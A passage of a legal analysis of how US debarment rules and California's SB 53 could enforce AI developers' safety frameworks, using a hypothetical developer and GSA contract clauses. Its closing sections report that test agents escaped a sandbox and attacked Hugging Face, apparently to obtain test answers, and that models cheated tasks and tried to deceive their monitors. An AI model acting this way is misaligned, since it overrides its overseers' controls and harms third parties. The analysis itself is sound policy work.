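GSA changed its approach to developers whose AI systems are sold through a reseller with each version of the clause. The March draft made the prime contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even if that company was not a subcontractor. The June draft divided the supply chain into four roles, which Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes as developer, operator, integrator and service provider. Each role had its own flow-down clause. A prime contractor could also show compliance by collecting attestations from the companies in its supply chain, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). An attestation might be useful evidence of what a developer had said, but it would support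 this cause for debarment only if it were part of a subcontract.

In the final version, GSA replaced the four roles with a rule based on who handles government data. A prime contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model, but the definition of "subcontractor" includes only companies that process, transmit or handle government data. An executive at the chipmaker Nvidia had urged GSA to make obligations follow "the data, not the model's authorship".

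This leaves out some of the companies whose frameworks matter most. A developer is probably outside the definition if it never handles the agency's data and licenses its model to a cloud company that runs it on separate servers. It could then abandon its framework without violating any term that GSA requires the reseller to pass on. A developer that runs its model on its own servers does receive the agency's prompts, so the clause should reach it through the reseller.

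#### Remedies

GSA's remedies mostly let the government stop using a model and recover costs. Under the March draft, the government could suspend use of a system until the contractor fixed the system's performance problems. If the government terminated the contract for breach of the "Unbiased AI Principles", which required truthful and politically neutral output, it could also charge the contractor for reasonable decommissioning costs.

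The June draft gave contractors more protection. They would owe decommissioning costs only if they failed to fix a problem after specific written notice. GSA also added a cap on liability but left the percentage blank. In the final clause, GSA set the cap at 25% of the affected order and reserved the right to suspend use of a model "at any time".

Suspending use of a model affects one contract, while suspending a company under subpart 9.4 closes off new contracts across the executive branch. Any sufficiently serious violation of a contract term can support a debarment case, even though debarment is not one of the listed remedies.

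### When keeping the framework breaks the contract

A developer can also violate a contract by following its framework. GSA's March draft took priority over any conflicting policy of the contractor or the company that supplied the AI. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* calls this a departure from about a decade of GSA trying to accommodate sellers' commercial terms. The draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the seller's "discretionary policies".

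Suppose an agency that had bought Corvane's model under those terms asked the model to plan a lawful attack on a foreign network. Corvane's framework requires a monitor that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. Corvane adopted the framework voluntarily, so the agency could call it a discretionary policy. Corvane would have to either violate the contract by leaving the monitor on or breach the framework by turning it off for the agency.

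Under an exception in the draft, GSA did not require a company to retrain its model or alter the model's weights. A company that had trained its model to refuse such requests might therefore have been able to leave the refusals in place, while a company with an equally strict framework that relied on a separate monitor would have had to disable it.

Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the ban on refusals to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 after the company kept its restrictions on how its AI could be used.

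Law firms disagree about whether GSA removed the ban in June. Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions that GSA left largely unchanged. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* reports that GSA removed both the ban and the licence for any lawful purpose. The firms agree that GSA narrowed the licence to the work described in the contract. This makes Jenner & Block's account more plausible, because a broad duty never to refuse would fit poorly with a licence limited to specific work.

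Conflicts are possible even without the ban. The June draft required "eyes off" processing, with technical controls to stop a company's staff from viewing government data. Many misuse monitors would be less reliable if no one could read the requests they flagged. A developer whose framework promised human review of suspected cyberattacks would have had to exempt its government customers or find another way to check the alerts. The draft also barred developers from using government data to improve their models, which could prevent them from learning from misuse attempts by someone with a government account.

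The final clause still overrides a contractor's policies, but only where they conflict with it, so a developer can usually keep its framework and comply with the clause. If the agency tells a company that the contract requires it to disable a safeguard, and the company refuses on principle, the company has knowingly failed to perform. That refusal fits the FAR's example of a willful failure better than most breaches of a safety framework would.

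The developer could reasonably argue that the breach was not serious enough to justify debarment, because it had told the agency about the safeguard before signing and had acted openly, and because the agency could buy from someone else. That should persuade an official who wants to know whether the company deals honestly, but it may not persuade one who is more concerned with whether the company will perform its next contract.

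The parties can avoid both problems by settling the question before they sign. They could agree that the framework prevails over the agency's instructions for certain dangerous capabilities, or that a particular government team may use a model without the usual monitor. A developer whose framework has no exception for government customers would also need to amend the framework before accepting the second arrangement.

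### A debarment cause for a single clause

The FAR Council has recently shown how the government could make a particular contract promise much easier to enforce through debarment. The model text dated April 2026 includes a new cause, 9.406-2(b)(1)(viii), for failing to comply with clause 52.222-90, "Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors". (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.)

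Under the general cause, an agency could already debar a contractor for violating any clause, but only if the violation was "so serious as to justify debarment". The new cause covers any failure to comply with clause 52.222-90. The official must still consider seriousness when deciding whether to debar, but no longer has to prove it to establish a cause.

The other change is that the Federal Acquisition Regulation's model text now lists failure to comply with the diversity clause, 52.222-90, as a cause for suspending a company. An official can therefore suspend a company on adequate evidence that it broke that clause. Violating a government contract is not otherwise a listed cause, so an official cannot suspend a company for breaking a safety clause unless another cause also applies.

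The government could do the same for AI safety. It would need a FAR clause requiring developers to follow their frameworks for the models they supply, and a line in section 9.406-2 making non-compliance a cause for debarment. A matching line in the suspension rules would let officials act before an investigation ended. Congress would not have to pass a statute, and agencies could start using the new text through class deviations before formal rulemaking. GSA has a standard AI clause, but the FAR has no debarment cause tied to it.

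A later administration could withdraw the clause and the cause for debarment without going to Congress. Making every failure to follow a framework a potential ground for debarment would be a mistake if developers could still choose how much to promise, because they would have a strong reason to write vaguer frameworks.

#### Challenges in court

Clause 52.222-90 implements an executive order by President Trump. Opponents of the administration's diversity policy have challenged a related order in court. That order, issued in January 2025, required contractors to certify that they operated no diversity programmes that violated anti-discrimination law. A federal judge in Maryland blocked the requirement the following month, but the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit put that ruling on hold in March 2025 and overturned it in February 2026.

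A safety clause would probably face a different objection, that it exceeds the president's power over procurement. The statute granting that power allows the president to set policies for an economical and efficient purchasing system. In 2021 President Biden relied on it to require contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. Appeals courts for the Sixth and Eleventh Circuits concluded that he had probably exceeded his authority. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, in a decision it later vacated.

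A clause about the safety of an AI system that the government is buying is much more closely connected to purchasing than a vaccination rule is, because an agency has an obvious interest in whether its own software can be turned against it. The connection is weaker if the clause also governs models that the developer sells only to private customers, because the president would then be using federal contracts to regulate an industry. A developer could plausibly cite the vaccination cases against such a clause. Congress could answer that objection by authorising the clause in a statute.

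### Corvane with and without a contract term

In the base version of the invented case, Corvane has not violated any contract term, so the agency cannot debar the company under 9.406-2(b)(1)(i), however reckless it thinks the release was.

Adding GSA's clause to the contract might not change this. Corvane would have to notify the agency of a change that materially reduced safety guardrails, but it could argue that it had reduced nothing because the monitor was never running. The agency would have a better case if the new model replaced an older one with a working monitor, because the agency would then have lost a safeguard. Even then, Corvane's violation would be failing to notify the agency.

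Suppose the contract requires Corvane to follow the 1 January version of the framework for every model it supplies to the agency. The official can prove the term from the contract and the violation from the release logs. Because the chief executive had read the safety committee's record before the release, the violation is a willful failure to perform under any reasonable definition.

Corvane would probably argue that the violation was not serious. It might point out that the model worked as the agency expected, that nobody used it in an attack and that the monitor was only one term among many. These points have some weight, but the monitor was meant to prevent an attack. The agency had bargained for that protection, and Corvane knowingly withheld it. An official could reasonably find the violation serious enough to be a cause for debarment.

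Small changes to the contract would change the result. If it required Corvane to follow the framework "as amended", Corvane could delete the promise about the monitor the day before the release without breaching the contract. If it covered only the models supplied to the agency, Corvane would break its framework but not the contract by releasing the model to the public while still supplying the agency with an older, less capable one.

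If Corvane sold through a reseller that had promised the agency a working monitor but had not included that promise in its subcontract with Corvane, the reseller would be in breach. The official could not debar Corvane for violating a term the subcontract did not contain, even though Corvane decided to release the model.

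## When a statute makes the framework binding

In the base version of the invented case, no statute required Corvane to follow its framework. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to follow theirs, so one that breaches its published framework may also violate state law. But no cause in section 9.406-2 mentions state AI law, so a debarring official would have to fit the violation under a more general cause. The closest one, 9.406-2(a)(5), requires a conviction or a civil judgment.

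### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework, so a start-up with a very powerful model but little revenue does not need one.

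A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. It must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the risks of using its models internally. It does not have to adopt any particular threshold or safeguard, so it can limit what it must comply with by promising little.

The words "comply with" were a late addition to the bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July version, describes a duty to write, implement and publish a safety protocol, with a penalty of unspecified size. The committee also proposed annual outside audits of compliance, starting in 2030. The final Act includes the duty to comply without the audits, so noncompliance is clearly a violation the state can sue over, but the state has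 no auditor's report to prove it.

SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. If a developer's framework also contains promises about privacy or election misinformation, the developer could argue that those promises are not part of the framework SB 53 requires it to follow.

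#### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The framework a developer is following could therefore differ from the one on its website. A developer might drop a safeguard on Monday, release a model without it on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. It could claim to have complied with the framework in force on the day of release. The state could answer that a framework must be both published and followed, so an unpublished version cannot excuse a breach of the published one. The state's answer fits the purpose of the Act better, but the 30-day period gives the developer a credible argument. An official would want dated proof that the developer had changed the framework before the release.

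The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. An official could compare the report with the framework to see whether the developer had accounted for each promised safeguard.

#### Reporting and enforcement

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if someone is hurt. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the reporting threshold. Breaching a framework is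 not in itself an incident, so a developer has no duty to report releasing a model without a promised safeguard.

Two other provisions could bring a breach to a federal agency's attention. One lets the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government. The other protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, it may not stop them from telling "a federal authority" or retaliate against them for doing so.

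A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. The Act does not specify how to count violations, so a release to a million customers might be one violation or many. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and losing access to federal contracts could easily cost more.

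The same maximum penalty applies to late incident reports, missing documents and misleading statements. The statute has a good-faith exception for statements but none for failing to follow a framework. A court could therefore penalise a developer that had honestly misread its own framework, so an official could not safely infer bad character from a penalty alone.

### Changes in 2026, and laws in other states

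In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. It made the request near the end of the legislative session, and the legislature appears not to have amended the Act before the session ended.

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights two other California AI laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which together set up a system of state-recognised AI auditing. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, SB 813 adds a separate chapter to the Government Code and leaves SB 53's text unchanged. A California Senate press release says that from 1 January SB 813 will allow independent organisations to assess AI systems under a voluntary scheme. If a developer chose to be assessed, the results could give an official better evidence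 of whether a safeguard was working.

Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Both laws have stronger requirements than California's, according to The Next Web. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

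Whether a penalty can support debarment under 9.406-2(a)(5) depends on who imposes it, not on its size. If a state agency fined a developer without going to court, there would be no civil judgment, although the agency's findings could still support a suspension.

### Is a civil penalty for an "offense"?

Cause (a)(5) covers a conviction of, or civil judgment for, "any other offense indicating a lack of business integrity or business honesty", if the offense seriously and directly affects a contractor's present responsibility. SB 53 creates no crime, so no one can be convicted under it. A penalty ordered by a California court would be a civil judgment. It is harder to say whether that judgment would be for an "offense", because subpart 9.4 does not define the word.

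The narrow reading is that "offense" means a crime. Lawyers most often use the word this way, and the Supreme Court relied on that usage in *Kellogg Brown & Root v. United States ex rel. Carter* (2015). A wartime statute suspended the time limit for "any offense" involving fraud against the government, and the Court held that it applied to criminal charges but not to civil claims. The list before (a)(5) also supports this reading, since it includes embezzlement, theft, forgery and bribery. Under the narrow reading, a civil judgment would count only if the conduct was also a crime, as when a court orders a company to repay money it stole.

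The broad reading includes civil violations, and the wording of subpart 9.4 gives it considerable support. In the Department of Energy's copy of the text, cause (a)(1) and the definitions of "conviction" and "indictment" all refer to a "criminal offense", but cause (a)(5) omits "criminal". The word "other" also implies that the earlier items in the list are offenses, and one of them, violating antitrust statutes, can be a purely civil matter. Before debarring a company, an official should also consider whether its principals "tolerated the offense". That factor applies to every cause for debarment, including breach of contract, so "offense" there cannot mean only a crime.

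The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*, a legal overview from 2015, also uses "offense" loosely. It calls all the causes in paragraph (a) "integrity offenses", describes (a)(5) as a catch-all, and lists serious contract violations among the "offenses" in paragraph (b). This shows how specialists talk about the rule, but it is not a ruling on what (a)(5) means.

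No court appears to have decided whether a state civil penalty is for an "offense". The broad reading seems to me to fit the text better, because the statute in *Kellogg Brown & Root* was part of the criminal code and did not mention civil judgments. But an agency could not count on winning. Since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous regulation only if it is the agency's considered, official position. One debarring official's view of a rule that three agencies issue jointly would probably not qualify.

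### When a settlement counts as a civil judgment

The attorney general and a developer might well settle without the developer admitting anything. The FAR's definition of a civil judgment lists verdicts, decisions, settlements, stipulations and any "other disposition that creates a civil liability" for the alleged wrongs. It is unclear whether "that creates a civil liability" also applies to settlements or only to "other disposition".

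If the words about creating liability apply only to "other disposition", any settlement through which a court disposes of a case is a civil judgment. Courts often attach a qualifying phrase to the nearest item in a list, as the Supreme Court did in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016). But in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Court applied a closing phrase to everything before it, because that was the more natural reading. The word "other" favours the same approach, since it suggests that verdicts and settlements are also dispositions that create liability. On that reading, a settlement that created no liability would not count.

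Under either reading, the answer should depend on what the court ordered, not on the lack of an admission. Under the FAR's definition of a conviction, a criminal case resolved without a court counts only if the resolution "includes an admission of guilt", so the drafters knew how to require one. They put no such condition in the definition of a civil judgment.

| How the state's case ends | Is it a civil judgment under the FAR? |
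|---|---|
| The court finds a violation and orders a penalty | Yes |
| The court enters an agreed judgment ordering a penalty, with no admission | Probably, because the order creates a liability to pay for the violation |
| The developer pays, and the state drops the suit without a judgment | Doubtful, because the court may have disposed of nothing and created no liability |
| The developer and the state settle before any suit | No, because there is no civil action |

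An agency could not avoid the problem by using the Nonprocurement Common Rule, because that rule's definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil judgment* (2007), is almost identical and has the same ambiguity.

### Integrity, and a serious and direct effect

Even if a penalty is for an "offense", the offense must indicate a lack of business integrity or honesty to be cause for debarment. A judgment under SB 53 might not show this, because the state can win without proving that anyone knew of the breach. If an engineer misconfigured a safeguard and the company fixed it the next day, the company would have failed to comply with its framework, but the failure would indicate little about its integrity.

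A knowing breach, by contrast, can presumably show a lack of integrity even if the company deceived no one, because cause (a)(5) refers to integrity *or* honesty. A good example is a developer that published a promise, had a legal duty to keep it and decided not to because the safeguard would delay a release. The official would look in the court's decision for a finding on whether the breach was knowing. An agreed judgment usually contains no such finding, so it may prove very little about integrity even if it meets the definition of a civil judgment.

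The offense must also affect the contractor's present responsibility "seriously and directly". The link is most direct if the government was using the model that lacked the safeguard. It is weaker if the breach concerned a consumer product that no agency bought. Even then, an official could reason that a company that disregards one legal duty may disregard others.

Time can also weaken the link. In *Lion Raisins v. United States* (2001), as the Congressional Research Service recounts, the Department of Agriculture suspended a company for falsifying raisin certifications. The department had finished investigating in May 1999, then awarded the company five contracts, each requiring a finding that the company was responsible, before suspending it in early 2001. The Court of Federal Claims held that the old evidence could not "seriously and directly" affect the company's responsibility in 2001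 because the department had known about it throughout.

Commentators have strongly criticised the decision, and some courts have distinguished it while others have followed it. It is still a warning for any agency that waits for a state to sue, because a penalty case could take years and the agency might renew the developer's contract several times in the meantime. If the agency already knew the facts, the developer could argue that it had learned nothing new from the judgment. The agency would be in a stronger position if new evidence had emerged at trial, such as a message showing that executives knew the safeguard was missing.

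### Violations that no court has ruled on

An official cannot debar a developer under (a)(5) until there is a civil judgment, even if the developer clearly violated SB 53. Unless the framework was also a contract term, the only remaining cause that could plausibly cover the breach is the catch-all.

The attorney general's exclusive power to sue would not prevent a debarring official from relying on a violation of the statute, because that power concerns who may recover the penalty, and the official is not trying to recover one. But the official would have to decide what state law required before any California court had done so. If the framework's wording was in dispute, as it was with GPT-5.3-Codex, the official might reasonably wait for a court to rule.

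An agency can suspend a contractor before any court judgment if it has adequate evidence that the contractor committed an offense indicating a lack of business integrity. The argument about the meaning of "offense" applies here too, but an official who adopted the broad reading could suspend a developer while California was still investigating.

Such a suspension might end before the state's case does. Suspensions generally cannot exceed 12 to 18 months unless legal proceedings have begun. The FAR defines legal proceedings as criminal cases and civil cases "to which the Government is a party", and "the Government" there ordinarily means the federal government. A civil suit by California would therefore probably not extend the suspension.

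California has not yet obtained a penalty judgment under SB 53. Its November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

### Promises made to a state by agreement

A developer can also bind itself to a state without a statute. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) as part of a corporate restructuring that turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court and had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments,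 including that the corporation put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, according to Mondaq.

Commitments like these would be difficult to use as a cause for debarment. A contract with California is not a "Government contract" under 9.406-2(b)(1)(i), which concerns contracts with the federal government. The memorandum is not a civil judgment either, because no court approved it to resolve a lawsuit. If OpenAI broke a commitment and California won a suit to enforce it, the judgment would be for breaking an agreement, which fits the word "offense" less naturally than violating a statute does.

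A promise to prioritise safety also differs from a promise to run a particular safeguard. If OpenAI released a model without a safeguard listed in its framework, that might be evidence that the company had put something else ahead of safety, but it would not automatically violate the commitment to the state. An official would again have to rely on the catch-all, and could point out that OpenAI had made its promise to a public authority and received something valuable in return.

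### Federal preemption and the bills in Congress

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself override a state statute. Congress has not passed a law that does so. In August 2026 The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked while the administration tried to stop states from acting alone.

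If a court struck down SB 53's framework provisions, following a framework would become voluntary again. The FAR lists reversal of the underlying judgment as a reason to reduce a debarment, so a developer debarred because of an SB 53 judgment could ask for a shorter exclusion if a court reversed it. Politics could matter before any such ruling, because debarring officials work for the executive branch, and an administration that was challenging state AI laws in court would have little desire to debar a company for breaking one.

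SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If an agency's contract required a developer to turn off a monitor that its framework promised, the developer could follow the contract without violating the Act. The exception does not mention contracts with resellers, so a developer that sold through one might have to breach either its subcontract or state law.

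Three federal proposals could eventually matter more than the state laws. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but a company forbidden to release one model could still sell agencies another. Without an express contracting bar, a violation of any of the three would still have to fit one of the FAR's causes for debarment.

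Congress has written such bars before. The Congressional Research Service lists statutes that exclude companies for particular violations. The Clean Air Act bars a company only after a criminal conviction, and only at the facility where the violation occurred. Under the Drug-Free Workplace Act, the head of the contracting agency can exclude a company without a conviction, for up to five years. A bar modelled on that Act would let an agency exclude a developer for breaking its framework without deciding whether the breach was an "offense".

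### Corvane after a penalty judgment

Suppose Corvane had revenues of $2 billion last year, its model exceeds the computing threshold, and the framework on its website is the one SB 53 requires. California sues over the April release. Corvane argues that its promise to run a misuse monitor had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, because attacking one network would rarely cause $1 billion in damage. The court rejects the argument because the same model could attack many networks or a critical one. It finds that the chief executive knew the monitor was not ready, and imposes a $1 million penalty.

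With a civil judgment, the agency's official does not need to prove the breach again. The finding about the chief executive is good evidence of a lack of business integrity, and the breach directly affects Corvane's responsibility because the agency was using the unprotected model. Corvane's best argument is that conduct punished by a civil penalty is not an "offense". The official would be wise to cite the catch-all as well in the notice of proposed debarment, so that the case does not depend on that word.

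If Corvane had instead agreed to a judgment for the same amount without admitting anything, the official would probably still have a civil judgment, but no finding that the chief executive knew. The safety committee's record could provide evidence of that knowledge, although Corvane might dispute what the record meant and ask for a hearing. If Corvane had settled before California sued, the official could not use (a)(5).

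The outcome would also change if Corvane's revenues were $400 million. SB 53 would not require it to have a framework, California could not penalise it for breaching one, and the official would be in the same position as at the start of the base version of the case.

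## When a developer misstates its compliance

Suppose Corvane had released its model without the misuse monitor and then announced that the monitor was running. The debarring official would have a more familiar case, because two of the causes in section 9.406-2 plainly cover lying. Paragraph (a)(3) covers a conviction or civil judgment for wrongs that include "making false statements". Paragraph (a)(1) covers fraud in connection with winning or performing a public contract.

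The official has less to justify when relying on a judgment for a false statement than on a penalty for the breach itself. Paragraph (a)(3) lists false statements, so the official does not have to fit the conduct under "any other offense" in (a)(5). Only (a)(5) requires that the conduct "seriously and directly" affect present responsibility. A false statement can fall under (a)(3) even if it had nothing to do with a government contract.

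Lies can also be easier to prove than breaches. A developer whose framework promises "appropriate monitoring" can argue about what is appropriate. But if its system card states that a monitor checks every request, the official can test that claim against the server logs. Developers that write vague frameworks may still make precise claims when they release a model, answer a journalist or fill in a customer's security questionnaire.

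### Deceiving the public under federal law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the long-standing test for deception. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way, meaning one likely to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

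The FTC can apply this test to voluntary promises. Seven AI companies made safety pledges at the White House in July 2023, and Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argued that the FTC could enforce them. The FTC had already acted against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States. The agency judges a statement by its "net impression" on an ordinary consumer, so hedging does not always protect a company. The law firm acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have seldom tested this use of section 5.

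Privacy Shield is an imperfect comparison, because anyone could check whether a company held a current certification. OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, so a statement that they do is closer to an opinion. But in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can be misleading if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. By the same reasoning, a developer that called its safeguards sufficient without mentioning that its safety committee disagreed could be deceiving its customers.

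A developer might also argue that its framework is immaterial because hardly any consumer reads it. This argument has some force when the customers are people using a chatbot to plan holidays. It is much weaker when they are businesses that compare suppliers' safety documents before buying, or when the developer repeats its claim of compliance in its advertising.

In the base version of the hypothetical case, Corvane says nothing about whether it complied, but its framework is still on its website. A customer who read the promise there would reasonably conclude that the monitor was on. The FTC could treat that as a false implied claim. A debarring official would find it harder to treat it as "making false statements", because that phrase describes a lie more naturally than a misleading silence.

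Now suppose Corvane's release report states, "Every safeguard our framework requires was running at launch." The claim is express, and the chief executive knew it was false. The rest of this section uses this version of the case.

### Deceiving the public under California law

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, as Fortune (2026) noted in reporting on GPT-5.3-Codex. Only large developers face the Act's civil penalty.

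Neither ban applies if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere but careless statement is still a violation. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have relied on this exception by pointing to the framework's ambiguous wording and its own experts' review. Corvane could not rely on it because its chief executive knew the statement was false.

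California's Unfair Competition Law is broader. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices by any company, including one too small for SB 53's penalties. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the state must show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that the company knew its statement was false or that anyone relied on it. The state can also sue under the "unlawful" branch over a violation of almost any other law, which could include SB 53.

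The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation. Penalties can still add up to a large sum because courts may count each deceptive communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California brought the first major case testing these ideas against a frontier developer. The case arose from an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents were powered by GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous cyber activity, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

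The agents escaped by exploiting a software vulnerability. They then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to obtain the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents were involved and that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

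#### The statements California calls deceptive

In its complaint, the California Attorney General objects to several assurances that OpenAI gave the public:

- it used appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- it monitored its models robustly;
- it tested them in secure environments, fortified well enough to keep them from breaking out;
- it kept its experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight.

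California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while training and experimenting with its models. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), describes models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems monitoring them.

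Bonta also accuses OpenAI of concealing how often it lost control of agents during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 such incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27.

If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, the fact that it learned of a multi-day attack from the victim is strong evidence that the promise was untrue. The gap between 80 and 27 is weaker evidence by itself, because the two figures may be based on different definitions of losing control. And publishing an incomplete list is a false statement only if the company implied that the list was complete.

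The allegation about internal policies comes closest to an alleged breach of a safety framework. A debarring official would need to know which policies Bonta means. A private instruction to staff could be evidence that OpenAI knew what precautions it ought to take, but it could not have misled the public, who never saw it.

#### The laws in the case

The complaint's caption lists the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public bodies act against a public nuisance. It does not list SB 53.

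There are plausible reasons for this choice. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, and the state had already concluded that the attack did not meet the Act's threshold for reporting. The Unfair Competition Law also offers remedies that suit the case better. Bonta wants the court to stop the alleged practices, order the defendants to return improperly obtained money and surrender profits, and make each defendant pay $2,500 for each violation. He could still use SB 53 through the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law.

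#### OpenAI's answer and the current stage

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since the attack, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. This mostly answers the nuisance claim, because better safeguards after July would make further harm less likely but would not affect whether earlier statements were true.

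Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. A Reuters report published a week later in The Jerusalem Post, *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, mentioned no ruling. Bonta pleads his allegations "on information and belief", and no court has found that OpenAI deceived anyone.

#### Other states and private plaintiffs

On 3 August, before Bonta responded, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They said that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection statutes, and demanded that it stop the kind of internal hacking evaluations that had led to the attack until it showed that it could run them safely.

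In the letter, the attorneys general also told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including its policies for keeping evaluations safe and any staff recommendations for further safeguards. Those records would matter to a debarring official, because a written warning that managers rejected could show that they knew a public assurance was false. The letter itself is not evidence of what managers knew, because the attorneys general drew their facts from press reports and from statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face.

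Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the attack, over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit's ten counts include fraudulent misrepresentation, and that the state's deceptive practices law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. To win on fraudulent misrepresentation, a plaintiff normally has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or made it recklessly. Florida's case has less to do with safety frameworks than California's, but a judgment on that count would fit (a)(3) better than many judgments under the Unfair Competition Law.

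Four nonprofits have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A private plaintiff can obtain a civil judgment that counts under the FAR but, unlike the attorney general, must first show that it lost money or property. The complaint opens with the actions of AI agents, such as hacking and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A ruling that it was unfair to build such agents would not be a judgment for making false statements.

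### Which outcomes would satisfy (a)(3)

If there is a conviction or civil judgment, the official still has to check that it was for making a false statement. California could win its case against OpenAI without getting such a judgment, because the court might order OpenAI to improve its testing solely because the tests were a public nuisance.

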